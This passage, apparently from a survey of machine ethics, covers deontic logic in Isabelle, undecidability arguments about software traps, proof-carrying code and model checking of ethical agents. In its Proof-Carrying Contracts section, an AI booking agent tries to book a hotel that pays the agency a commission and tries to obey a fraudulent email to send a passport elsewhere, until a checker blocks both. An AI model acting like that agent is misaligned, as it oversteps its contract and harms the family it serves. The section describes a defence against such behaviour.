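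Isabelle proves automatically that the three versions agree. The proof is by induction. The versions agree on the simplest formulas, and if they agree on the parts of a formula, they agree on the whole. A reader can therefore check the deep version against a textbook and then work with the lighter shallow version, which is easier for automatic provers. Sledgehammer found proofs for 36 of 38 true test statements in the lighter version, 34 in the heavier one and 33 in the deep one.

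These automated proofs cover only propositional modal logic, which has no "all" or "some" and no conditional duties. They extend easily to standard deontic logic, because the versions agree on every model, including those that meet the requirement in step 4. But standard deontic logic fails on Chisholm's puzzle, and other logics need their own faithfulness proofs.

### Chisholm's sentences in two logics

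In Chisholm's puzzle, Jones ought to operate but doesn't, and four ordinary sentences about him lead to a contradiction in standard deontic logic. Furbach and colleagues had already found drawbacks in two rewordings of a similar puzzle. In *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026) use Isabelle to test all four ways of placing the obligation operator in the two conditional sentences. As before, s means that Jones operates and t means that he tells the patient he will. Sentence 1, O(s), and sentence 4, not s, are the same in all four versions.

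| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Isabelle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| O(s → t) | ¬s → O(¬t) | The four sentences are contradictory. |
| O(s → t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1. |
| s → O(t) | ¬s → O(¬t) | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4. |
| s → O(t) | O(¬s → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies occur. |

In English the sentences are consistent and none follows from the others, so every translation fails.

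Dyadic deontic logics replace the operator with a conditional obligation, O(q/p), which means "q is obligatory, given p". System E, from the philosopher Lennart Åqvist, ranks worlds from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best worlds among those where p holds. A world is best among them if it is at least as good as all the others. An unconditional duty, O(q), is true if q holds in all the best worlds overall.

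The four sentences become O(s), O(t/s), O(¬t/¬s) and ¬s. A model with four worlds makes them all true:

| World | Does Jones operate? | Does he tell the patient he will? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Best |
| B | Yes | No | Second |
| C (actual) | No | No | Third |
| D | No | Yes | Worst |

Jones operates in A, the best world overall, so O(s) is true. A is also the best world in which he operates, and he tells the patient there, so O(t/s) is true. C is the best world in which he does not operate, and he does not tell the patient there, so O(¬t/¬s) is true. C is the actual world, so ¬s is also true.

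The old contradiction came from deriving both O(t) and O(¬t). O(t) still follows, since Jones tells the patient in the best world overall. O(¬t) no longer follows, because the fact that Jones is not operating does not turn "he ought not to tell, given that he does not operate" into an unconditional duty not to tell. His failure to operate changes which world is actual but not how the worlds are ranked. The two duties are about different groups of worlds, so they cannot contradict each other.

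A drawback of this solution is that E alone does not determine what Jones should do now that he has failed to operate. A robot would have to put the relevant facts into the condition and derive what is obligatory given those facts. Somebody has to decide which facts are relevant.

Benzmüller and colleagues mechanically tested rules with the same structure, based on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Companies must process personal data lawfully. If they process data unlawfully, they must erase it. A separate agreement with the customer obliges them to keep data they processed lawfully. Benzmüller and colleagues also assumed that a company had unlawfully processed the data of a man called Peter.

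In standard deontic logic, Nitpick found no model of the rules, and a prover derived a contradiction from them within a few milliseconds. The provers also derived that the company must erase Peter's data, that it must keep the data, and that it is obligatory to kill Mary, the other person in the example. In E, Nitpick found a model of the rules and a counterexample to the claim that killing Mary is obligatory.

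The model establishes consistency, because no sound proof can derive a contradiction from sentences that are all true in some model. The provers also failed to derive a contradiction in E before their time ran out, but this alone would be weak evidence. The result holds for the situation in the example, and the rules could still conflict under a different set of facts.

### Gewirth and Kant

The largest ethical theory in the 2019 paper comes from the philosopher Alan Gewirth. His Principle of Generic Consistency, which is related to the golden rule, holds that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. The argument starts from the first person. I act for some purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose, so they are necessary goods for me, and I must claim a right to them. The same reasoning applies to every other agent.

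David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in a dyadic deontic logic combined with a logic for words like "I", whose reference depends on the speaker. Isabelle verified the main steps, and the provers helped reveal and fix some minor problems in the original. The result is conditional on the axioms, including explicit ones about goodness and well-being that support the controversial step from "this is good for me" to "there is a duty to respect it". A critic can therefore accept that the proof is valid but identify which axioms to dispute and reject the conclusion.

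Kant's formula of the universal law is attractive to machine ethicists for another reason. It tells agents to act only on principles that they could consistently will everyone to follow, so nobody has to list forbidden actions in advance. An earlier formalisation by Singh (2022) uses a dyadic deontic logic and was tested in Isabelle. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, builds a new logic around the agent's maxim, which combines an action with its purpose. The test has three steps:

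1. Generalise the maxim into a law under which everyone with that purpose performs that kind of action.
2. Suppose that the agent wills both this law and the original maxim.
3. Add background facts about the world and look for a contradiction. If there is one, acting on the maxim is impermissible.

In Olson's main example, Karli gets money for travel from Jan by falsely promising to repay it. The background facts are that someone else also wants travel money, that a promise gets money only if the listener believes it, and that nobody believes such promises if anyone makes false ones. If Karli's maxim were a universal law, people would make false promises, so her promise would not get her the money. But by acting on the maxim, she wills that her promise get her the money, which is a contradiction.

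Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone in order to have more leisure. In the second case, the contradiction is that Karli must be alive to will anything, yet nobody survives without help. The purpose of an act also matters. A surgeon may cut a willing patient to save her life, because cutting for that purpose would still work if everyone did it.

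The test still depends partly on human moral judgement, because people supply both the maxim and the background facts. Olson acknowledges that murder might pass if it were described as "destroys a collection of cells". The third background fact, that a single false promise destroys all trust, is too strong. It implies that Karli's own promise already guarantees she won't get the money, so the contradiction follows from her maxim and the background facts without the universal law. Olson recognises that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" to express this.

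Olson wrote these proofs by hand. In a proof assistant, a designer could delete the universal law, run the prover again and see that the contradiction remains. The logic also has no model theory yet, so nobody can show that its proof rules are sound or complete. Since a maxim is permissible only if no contradiction follows, a prover too weak to find a contradiction would wrongly permit the maxim, as with the doctrine of double effect.

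### Articles of the EU AI Act

Laws are easier to obtain than ethical theories because they are already written down. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) encodes part of Article 5, which bans practices such as harmful subliminal manipulation. Sledgehammer proved that an example system was prohibited. When the system's description left out some relevant facts, Nitpick correctly found a counterexample.

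The Act also contains duties of Chisholm's kind. Providers must make sure that high-risk systems comply with its requirements, and must take corrective action if a system does not. Lawniczak encodes two such cases in a dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones. Nitpick found a model for each, and Sledgehammer derived the duties that should follow from a breach.

Representing who has each duty was harder, and it matters because the Act treats providers and importers differently. Lawniczak embedded a "see to it that" logic with operators for time and obligation. Sledgehammer proved most of its axioms and refuted none, but Nitpick found no model, presumably because all the models are infinite. Lawniczak also tried two ways of adding agents to the Carmo and Jones logic. Nitpick found models with at most two worlds for one version and only one world for the other. In a model with a single world,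 nobody can break a duty, because there is no other world in which somebody fulfils it.

The experiments do not yet cover beliefs, time, exceptions or vague terms, all of which are central to the Act. For example, a provider must take corrective action when it considers, or has reason to consider, that a system does not comply.

### How much a successful check proves

A consistency proof always relies on another system. An Isabelle proof that some rules are consistent, for example, relies on higher-order logic, which might itself be inconsistent. Gödel proved that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A stronger system could prove higher-order logic consistent, but we would then have to assume that the stronger system is consistent.

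Defenders can reply that this worry hardly matters when the model is small. Benzmüller and colleagues note that users can always inspect the models Isabelle returns, and anyone can check the four worlds in the Jones example by hand. The worry is more serious for theories that have only infinite models. The 2026 paper by Benzmüller and colleagues also cites a machine-checked proof that a version of higher-order logic encoded inside higher-order logic is sound, complete and consistent. This proof is good evidence that the encoding is right, but by Gödel's theorem the outer system must have stronger assumptions than the inner one.

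A more practical problem is that Nitpick examines only finite models, so when it finds no counterexample, there may still be one that is infinite or too large for the search to reach. The same limit affects consistency tests, as Lawniczak found with the "see to it that" logic. The group answered in 2019 that early experiments quickly expose unsuitable logics, while there is still time to choose another. That is sensible advice for a designer with alternatives, but some duties may need the logics for which finite search fails. Benzmüller calls tools for finding infinite models an important challenge for further research.

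The proof checker could also contain a bug. Isabelle limits this risk by checking every proof with a small trusted core, so the large external provers that Sledgehammer uses can suggest a proof but cannot certify it. In Benzmüller's tests of the lighter embedding, Isabelle failed to rebuild two of the proofs these provers had found. The core does not check Nitpick's models, but Benzmüller cites a method for turning its counterexamples into statements Isabelle can verify.

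Researchers have also verified proof checkers, including HOL Light, and they can repeat a proof in different software. An automatic prover found an inconsistency that people had overlooked in the original axioms of Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Benzmüller later rebuilt the work in another proof assistant, Lean 4, and obtained the same inconsistency. Two independently built checkers could share an error, but this is much less likely than an error in one.

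### Moving the checks into the robot

Almost all of this work happens at design time, with a person choosing the definitions, reading the models and deciding what to try next. Benzmüller and colleagues argue, however, that the data-protection example shows a machine can reason about broken rules while running. Higher-order logic is undecidable, but they point out that their embeddings can translate decidable problems into decidable parts of it, which specialised provers handle well.

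The reply shows that run-time use is possible for small problems, but not that a robot could rely on it. The example had four rules, one fact about ownership and one breach, and the researchers gave Sledgehammer up to twenty seconds per query. They describe the test as only a first step and leave the use of LogiKEy in cars, homes and social robots to future research.

In 2011 the philosopher Gert-Jan Lokhorst proposed giving the robot some of the designer's job. He called this computational meta-ethics, meaning that the robot reasons about its own moral reasoning. His imagined robot has seven modules for different non-deontic logics, a module with the principles of Ernst Mally's 1926 deontic logic, and a monitor that decides which of the seven logics to combine with Mally's principles. The monitor applies four tests:

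| Formula | Meaning | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| A → O(A) | Whatever happens is obligatory. | Not provable |
| O(A) → A | Whatever is obligatory happens. | Not provable |
| O(A or B) → (O(A) or O(B)) | A duty to do one of two things is always a duty to do a particular one. | Not provable |
| O(A) → ¬O(¬A) | Duties never conflict. | Provable |

For each formula, the monitor runs a theorem prover and a counterexample finder at the same time until one succeeds. Only one of the seven logics passed all four tests: KR, which restricts when one statement may imply another.

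The logic KR is undecidable, so a prover may run forever without reaching an answer. Lokhorst noted that this would be fatal for a robot on a battlefield or in a hospital, though it did not happen in his tests. The prover needed several hours for two of the formulas in one of the other logics, and one refutation took some human ingenuity.

He offered the design only as a proof of concept. People still make the most important choices, because they write the four tests and the monitor cannot check whether those tests are the right ones. None of the tests covers what a robot should do after somebody breaks a duty, and in KR a contradiction still implies every statement. A robot's logic could therefore pass the robot's own check and still fail to handle a case like that of the surgeon Jones.

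## A railway switch that no algorithm can always judge

Lokhorst's chosen logic, KR, could leave a robot's prover running forever. A designer might choose a decidable logic to avoid this, but Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, argue that no logic will help with some moral choices. They describe a situation in which one of two actions is clearly right and the robot has all the relevant information, and prove that no algorithm can always find the right one. They were responding to claims that weapons programmed with the Geneva Conventions would behave better than human soldiers.

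### Four trolleys

The argument uses three variants of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley is heading for some children and the only other track leads to workers, so no choice is absolutely right. In the second, a known villainess stands at a switch, apparently about to send the trolley towards the workers, and you can stop her only by shooting her. But she is about to renounce evil, so the shot would injure her for nothing. In the third, she does pull the lever, but unknown to you the switch has rusted and won't move. The second and third cases each have a right choice, but neither a human nor a robot could recognise it, because the deciding facts are unavailable.

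In the fourth variant, all the facts are available. The railway is installing an automatic controller for the switch, built by the same villainess, an engineer who says she has reformed. Her software might contain a trap that is triggered on a certain date, for example, or by a particular sequence of signals, and sends a train onto a closed track where people are working. She delivers the controller in person and hands over its complete source code.

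A robot must decide whether to keep her in custody. It must eventually release her and let her install the software if no input could make the software misdirect a train. Otherwise, it must keep her in custody. The software is deterministic, so its source code determines which choice is right, and the robot has no deadline.

In another version, the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning its running time grows at most in proportion to the length of its input. Englert and colleagues prove that the robot still cannot always judge correctly, even though such a program can never loop forever. They deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard could do better.

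Hidden code is common in real software. Englert and colleagues mention "Easter eggs", which programmers hide for fun and which appear only after a particular input, and the Michelangelo virus, which took effect only on a specific date.

### The halting problem and the switch

The proof starts from the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Running the program answers only half of the question. If it stops, you will see it stop, but if it is still going after a year, it might stop tomorrow or never. Turing proved that no program can answer the question in every case:

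1. Suppose there were a program H that could take any program B and any input y and always say correctly whether B stops on y.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When D receives the text of a program B, it asks H whether B stops if its input is its own text. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have answered yes, which sends D into an endless loop. If D never stops, H must have answered no, which makes D stop.
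4. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues extend this to software that always finishes quickly. They state in Proposition 10 that no algorithm can decide, for every linear-time program with one marked line, whether some input makes the program reach that line. In the railway example, the marked line is the instruction that sends a train onto the closed track.

The proof turns any halting question into a question about a switch controller. Take any program B and any input y, and write a controller A that works as follows:

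1. A receives an input that is n bits long. Only the length matters.
2. A simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, A jumps to the marked line and then stops.
4. Otherwise, A stops at a different, harmless line.

A always finishes because it simulates only n steps, and with an efficient simulation, its running time is proportional to n. Suppose B stops on y after 5,000 steps. Then any input of at least 5,000 bits makes A misdirect a train. If B never stops on y, A never misdirects a train. So A is dangerous if and only if B stops on y, and a robot that could tell whether any such controller is dangerous could solve the halting problem.

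The engineer's promise doesn't help because it covers each run separately. The robot can quickly find out what A does with any one input, but there are infinitely many inputs, and the trap may be triggered only by one longer than any the robot has tried. For example, B might be a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved mathematical conjecture. The engineer is then innocent if and only if the conjecture is true, so the robot must determine whether it is true before it can release her.

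A robot that tries every input in turn will eventually find a trap if there is one, but no robot can always confirm that there is none. Designers can therefore build a robot that never releases a guilty engineer, as long as they accept that it will hold some innocent engineers forever.

### How far the result reaches

The moral rule in this example is simple, but the robot cannot always work out a certain fact about a piece of software. An antivirus program would have the same limit. The dilemma also requires a rule that makes the engineer's freedom depend on her program. A sensible railway could release her without installing the controller.

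*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion. It presents the halting problem as a fundamental limitation of all computational systems, including artificial agents, and compares its significance to that of Descartes's "cogito, ergo sum". But few moral decisions require predicting what an arbitrary program will do. For instance, a drug decision that depends on ten yes-or-no facts does not involve the halting problem.

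The theorem matters more when people are judging the robot. Englert and colleagues note that Proposition 10 also applies to a robot's own software. Rice's theorem, a broader result, states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) recommends teaching students that guarantees about "aligned" AI can therefore never be total. In *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, Brennan (2023) uses the halting problem to show that regulators cannot have a procedure that determines in advance, for all AI systems and all inputs, whether a system will consistently follow an ethical norm. Brennan accepts, however, that compliance is decidable for some systems.

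These results all concern a single method that must work for every program. For any one controller, a correct judge trivially exists, since either a program that always prints "release" or one that always prints "detain" gives the right answer. The theorem does not prevent a designer from writing one simple ethical reasoner and proving it correct.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) conclude that engineers should build AI systems from proven parts instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. One of their designs takes any model that always halts and passes each output to a "judge" program. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a harmless one. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge, which for an ethical robot means writing the ethical code. The design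 also needs a harmless output to substitute, and R2, the hospital robot with the patient in pain, had none.

Proposition 10 also relies on inputs of unlimited length, but real machines have finite memory. A computer with M bits of memory has at most 2^M states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, which makes the question decidable. In practice this is often infeasible. Melo and colleagues point out that checking one computer this way would take a much larger computer, which would itself need checking.

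Real railway systems can be verified without checking every state. An interlocking prevents signals and points, the movable rails at junctions, from being set dangerously. Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs*, put the number of potentially reachable states at about 2^2,000, a number with more than 600 digits. Yet their tool, SafeCap, can check an interlocking's program in minutes by using induction. For each safety rule, such as "points may move only when the track over them is clear", SafeCap tries to prove that the rule holds at the start and that no single update can break it. With about 50 rules and 10,000 possible updates, this takes about half a million small proofs.

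Iliasov and colleagues used SafeCap on 26 British interlockings. In six trial applications, it consistently found known errors, including some that people had planted. The prover failed on fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable statements, and each failure caused a false alarm. A malicious engineer could presumably write a program that produced far more false alarms, but the railway could refuse to install it.

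*Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) describes another approach, which relies on a railway having a finite number of signals, tracks and routes. A rule about "every signal" can then be written as a long list of statements about particular signals, without an undecidable logic. A program called a SAT solver searches for a situation that the system allows but the rule forbids. If there is none, the system satisfies the rule.

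*A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies such as Siemens, Alstom and the Paris transport operator RATP now routinely use model checking on interlockings. Early model checkers could handle only small networks.

These checks still have limits. Iliasov and colleagues consider it "almost hopeless" to prove the absence of collisions in the strictest sense, partly because drivers sometimes misjudge their braking and pass red signals. SafeCap instead checks that the program follows signalling principles, assuming that the equipment is wired as the plans show. Experts developed those principles over two centuries of running railways, whereas machine ethics has no comparably settled specification.

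### Refusing whatever arrives without a proof

The railway could also make the engineer prove that her controller is safe. In proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in 1997, a program's supplier attaches a proof of safety and the recipient checks it before running the program. The supplier may find it very hard to produce the proof, but checking it always finishes, because a proof is a finite list of steps and the checker only compares each step with the rules.

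If the proof system is sound and the checker works, a recipient who follows this policy never accepts a dangerous program but does reject some safe ones. Proposition 10 implies that this is unavoidable. Suppose every safe controller had a proof of its safety. The robot could then search all possible proofs and all possible inputs in parallel, and would eventually find either a proof of safety or an input that springs the trap. It would therefore always reach the right verdict, which Proposition 10 rules out. So some safe controllers must have no proof, whichever sound proof system the railway uses. An honest engineer will rarely write such a controller by accident, though, because she normally has reasons for thinking her program is safe and can try to turn them into a proof.

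The practical drawback is easier to see in Linux, which lets users add small programs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The eBPF verifier first checks each program and rejects any that it cannot show to be safe. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 code changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier, all to programs that were already safe. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to break up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of one caching system had to write seven programs instead of the two their design called for.

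Attaching proofs to programs can reduce the number of safe programs that a verifier rejects. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records into an 800-byte space. If the first record takes up u bytes, the program limits the second to 800 − u, so the total never exceeds 800. But the verifier tracks each quantity separately. It calculates that the second record could start as late as byte 800 and be up to 800 bytes long, for a total of 1,600, so it rejects the program. A 33-step proof shows that the total stays within 800. Two earlier projects showed that such proofs could get thousands of wrongly rejected programs accepted.

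The kernel's safety then depends on the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in an existing checker. It accepted some proof steps without checking them, and they showed that an attacker could forge a proof for an unsafe program. They wrote a replacement that is 1.3 times faster and proved in Lean that it accepts only valid proofs. Users must still trust the C compiler and the part of the kernel that works out what needs proving.

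### Drones, excuses and type approval

Englert and colleagues also give a military version of their example. Self-driving vehicles travel in tightly spaced convoys, and terrorists have tampered with the software of some of them, causing crashes that kill hundreds. The army wants drones that land on suspicious vehicles, read the autopilot's program, and use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. Proposition 10 implies that no drone can always determine whether a program is malicious.

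The army can still choose which mistakes its drones make. A drone that attacks only after finding an input that causes a crash will never attack a harmless convoy, but it may find the input too late. A drone that attacks unless it has a proof of harmlessness will kill innocent passengers whose autopilot is merely hard to verify. The same default, assuming danger until safety is proved, protected the workers in the railway example.

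The main political fear of Englert and colleagues is that governments will use the theorem to excuse war crimes. After a massacre, a government could call its weapon's behaviour "an unfortunate yet provably unavoidable exception". The researchers rightly regard this as a misuse of the theorem, which shows that every algorithm fails in some cases but doesn't show that a particular killing was one of them. A government that let a weapon fire without proof also chose to risk that kind of error.

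The paper supports calls to ban autonomous weapons and says it would be best never to develop them. Its theorem is a weak argument for a ban, because it applies to any computer, including one that controls a railway switch. The paper also acknowledges that the hard cases may be rare and artificial. Its concerns about responsibility are more persuasive. For example, if a drone with no identifiable owner crosses a border, nobody can tell whether this was a mistake or an act of aggression, or who was responsible.

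They also propose regulations for AI systems in general, including medical ones, while insisting that these don't justify autonomous weapons. A British robotics meeting had drawn up principles in 2010 about what designers "should" do, and Englert and colleagues want to turn them into binding requirements:

- Every AI system has a unique ID that lists its nation, manufacturer and model. Autonomous weapons also carry a visible sign, as human combatants must.
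- Only governments may own autonomous weapons. Civilians need a licence to buy or operate other intelligent machines.
- Each autonomous robot has a registered legal custodian, who is responsible for any offence.
- Producers must obtain type approval, as car makers do. The conditions depend on how well the machine predicts events, what it can physically do, what sensors and connections it has, and how far people can control it.
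- For approval, the producer supplies a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification.
- The machine keeps a log that anyone can read. Each entry needs a digital signature made with a secret key, which is stored in tamper-resistant hardware.

The proof requirement is compatible with Proposition 10, because the producer has to find the proof and the authority only has to check it. But the requirement does not solve the problem of validation, since no proof checker can establish whether a weapon's specification captures the laws of war. The signed log would help when the specification or its assumptions are wrong, because investigators could see what the machine recorded at the time.

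### Proofs for each action of an AI agent

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to AI agents that make bookings, send documents and pay for things on people's behalf. The agent must supply a proof for each action, but the paper doesn't try to prove that the agent itself is safe. The parties write a contract in a formal language. When the agent tries to use a tool, a program called the Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and allows the action only if the proof is correct.

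In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and the hotel gets a 5, which is still too low. Later, a fraudulent email tells the agent to send the passport to another address. The agent tries to obey, and the Airlock refuses again, having needed neither to detect the commission nor to recognise the fraud.

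This resembles the rule that Bringsjord and colleagues proposed for hospital robots in 2006, but here the agent searches for proofs and a separate program checks them. The agent can use any search method, including another AI system, without making the checker less reliable. The logic can even be undecidable, since the Airlock never has to decide whether a proof exists. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, provided their assumptions about the tools and the Airlock are true.

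They also partly solve the problem of a robot freezing while it looks for a proof. During the search, the Airlock runs a control routine that can wait, take corrective action, or end the contract and refund the money. Because the situation could change during the search, the agent must prove that its action will still be acceptable after a stated number of steps of this routine. This approach works for a holiday, because the family can cancel it, but it doesn't work for R2's patient.

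The guarantee depends on accurate descriptions of what each tool does and on a contract that matches what the parties meant. Some judgements also can't be reduced to a formula. In the travel example, an AI model chosen in advance rates the hotels, and its rating is treated as true, so a bad hotel mistakenly rated 8 would pass. An ethical code that forbids "needless suffering" would need a similar judge, and a proof would be no more reliable than that judge's verdicts.

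Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet measured how often agents can find the proofs they need in time. They want any such evaluation to count completed tasks as well as violations, because a system that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score.

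## An aircraft and a humanoid robot checked by model checking

No algorithm can verify every program, but a small program may have so few possible runs that a computer can examine them all. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues at British universities therefore keep the component that makes the ethical choice small and separate from the rest of the robot, then use a model checker to search everything that component could do. Their main examples are a hypothetical pilotless aircraft that must make an emergency landing and a real humanoid robot that tries to keep a person out of danger.

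### Beliefs, goals and plans

Both robots make their high-level choices with a program called a belief-desire-intention agent. In such an agent, a belief is a statement, true or false, in the agent's memory. A desire, or goal, is something the agent's plans should bring about, and an intention is a goal it is currently pursuing. A plan is a rule with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In an example from *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015), the trigger is the goal of eating, and the condition is that the agent believes it has money but no food. The steps are to go to the shop, buy food, go home, eat, and store the belief that it has eaten.

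In the longer talk titled *Verifiable Autonomy*, Fisher and Dennis describe an aircraft agent with 36 plans for taxiing, taking off, navigating, avoiding other aircraft and landing. They checked it against some of the Rules of the Air, which human pilots must follow. One rule requires all turns near an aerodrome to be to the left unless the pilot has other instructions, so they verified that the agent never turns right there without such instructions. Another rule requires two aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. Fisher and Dennis note that such rules may conflict, and these two would conflict if the aircraft met head-on near an aerodrome.

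### How the model checker explores every run

The team's tools form a free framework called MCAPL (Model-Checking Agent Programming Languages), which the team later also used for a smart home. One part helps engineers write interpreters in Java for agent languages. The other, AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), is the model checker. A published survey described MCAPL as unmaintained, but Dennis replied in a 2021 talk, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, that the team was maintaining it and archiving a release every year.

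AJPF runs a program and records every point at which the run could have gone differently. When the run ends, AJPF backs up to the latest of these points and tries the next alternative. During each run, a monitor compares the run with a description of forbidden runs and reports any match as a counterexample.

Fisher and Dennis illustrate the method with a program that picks a number from 1 to 4 at random and then moves it one step at a time towards 2. The requirement is that the number eventually equals 2, so a run is forbidden if it never reaches 2. The program has only four runs: 2; 1, 2; 3, 2; and 4, 3, 2. None of them is forbidden, so the requirement holds.

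Most of the alternatives a model checker must explore for a robot come from outside the agent, because the sensors might supply any combination of beliefs. Engineers therefore replace the rest of the robot, and the world, with an artificial environment that supplies every combination in turn. They write the properties to be checked in a temporal logic with operators for "always" and "eventually", and for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and latest action.

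AJPF runs the agent program itself, so nobody has to build a separate model that might be inaccurate. But AJPF is a Java system running inside another Java system, and according to Fisher and Dennis it takes minutes or hours where conventional model checkers take seconds.

### Choosing the least bad place to land

The aircraft's ethical policy is a list of principles, ranked by how bad it is to violate them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, restate the definition. Eφ means that the agent treats it as unethical to cause or allow φ to be false. The ranking must cover every pair of principles, though ties are allowed. From gravest to least grave, the aircraft's principles are:

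1. Do not harm people.
2. Do not harm animals.
3. Do not damage the aircraft itself.
4. Do not damage property.

The agent uses this policy only when something has gone wrong. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper that introduced the design, assume that the agent's ordinary plans are ethical, because engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. If no ordinary plan applies, or the agent has tried one without success, a separate planner proposes new plans and labels each with the principles it might violate. The agent then compares any two plans as follows:

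1. Find the gravest violation in each plan. The plan whose gravest violation is less serious is better.
2. If these are equally grave, the plan with fewer violations of that rank is better.
3. If the numbers are also equal, compare the plans in the same way at the next rank down.
4. If the plans do not differ at any rank, they are equally ethical.

A hospital robot that acts only on a proof of permissibility can freeze when every option is bad. The aircraft agent can still act, because its principles are soft constraints that it may violate when it has no better option. The military governor that inspired the design instead blocks any plan it classifies as unethical. The ranking also avoids Chisholm's puzzle, because all the principles apply all the time and no special duties begin only after a violation.

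In the emergency landing, the planner can offer up to four sites:

| Site | Principle at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Empty field | None |

Any of the four sites may be unavailable, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets of options. Dennis and Fisher used model checking to cover every combination. The policy gives these answers:

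| Available sites | Number of sets | Site the policy selects |
|---|---|---|
| The empty field, with or without others | 8 | Empty field |
| No empty field, but the road, the power-line field or both | 6 | Road or power-line field |
| Only the field containing people | 1 | Field containing people |

In two of the six sets in the middle row, both the road and the power-line field are available, and the policy ranks them equally. The 2013 version of the scenario used a more detailed list of concerns, in which landing under the power lines also risked hitting objects on the ground and damaging the aircraft, so the agent chose the road. The choice therefore depends on the labels as well as the ranking, and the agent takes the labels as given.

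The ranking is also crude, because Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not how badly. Landing in a field with one distant walker and landing on a crowded football pitch would both violate "do not harm people", so the agent would treat them as equally bad.

### What the search established about the aircraft

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, report that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Dennis, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, a 2023 talk, lists three ways in which the team varied the search:

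- They used unnamed plans with every combination of violations, and checked that the agent always chose the least unethical one.
- They fixed the plans and their consequences but varied which plans were available, as in the landing example.
- They fixed the plans and consequences but varied which plans succeeded.

The 2013 paper gives figures for a search of the last kind. An unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft is still on a collision course. The planner then offers three plans: turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right; return to base, which risks hitting the other aircraft; or make an emergency landing, which risks hitting the other aircraft and objects on the ground and breaks a rule about low flying. The agent tries turning left and, if that fails too, returns to base.

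AJPF explored both success and failure for each plan, and every order in which the agent might try the plans. The team checked four properties of the form "if the chosen plan violates this concern, every untried plan violates one that is at least as serious". Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

The four properties are weaker than the rule for comparing plans. Suppose turning left has failed and the agent wrongly prefers the emergency landing to returning to base. Both plans risk hitting the intruder, which is the most serious concern, so all four properties still hold even though the agent has chosen the plan with extra violations. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical plan. But people have to identify those properties, and a successful check doesn't show whether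 any are missing.

Another scenario in the 2013 paper shows why it also helps to check particular cases. The aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards an aircraft with people aboard. In the text, collision with the other aircraft has rank 4, the worst, and damage to the pilotless aircraft has rank 1. The printed program reverses these numbers. Since the paper reports that the aircraft turned left, this is presumably a misprint or a change of convention. But under the paper's rule, an agent using the printed numbers would continue into the other aircraft, and a proof that the agent obeys its ranking would succeed with either set of numbers.

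Dennis and Fisher's 2024 paper distinguishes two kinds of property that would catch different errors. Checking the first kind establishes that the program implements the ethical theory correctly, usually by showing that it always picks the least unethical option. Checking the second establishes that people chose the right rules, by testing scenarios in which they already know what they want the system to do. The landing check is of the second kind, because people had decided beforehand that the aircraft should use a road only when no empty field is available. A reversed ranking would fail this check.

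### A robot that simulates its options

The researchers had no real planner to label the aircraft's plans, so they wrote the plans and labels for each scenario by hand. A working robot has to predict consequences for itself, and Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a "consequence engine" that does so by simulation. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine in a form that AJPF could check.

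The robot is heading for a goal while a person walks towards a hole. Before each move, the engine takes these steps:

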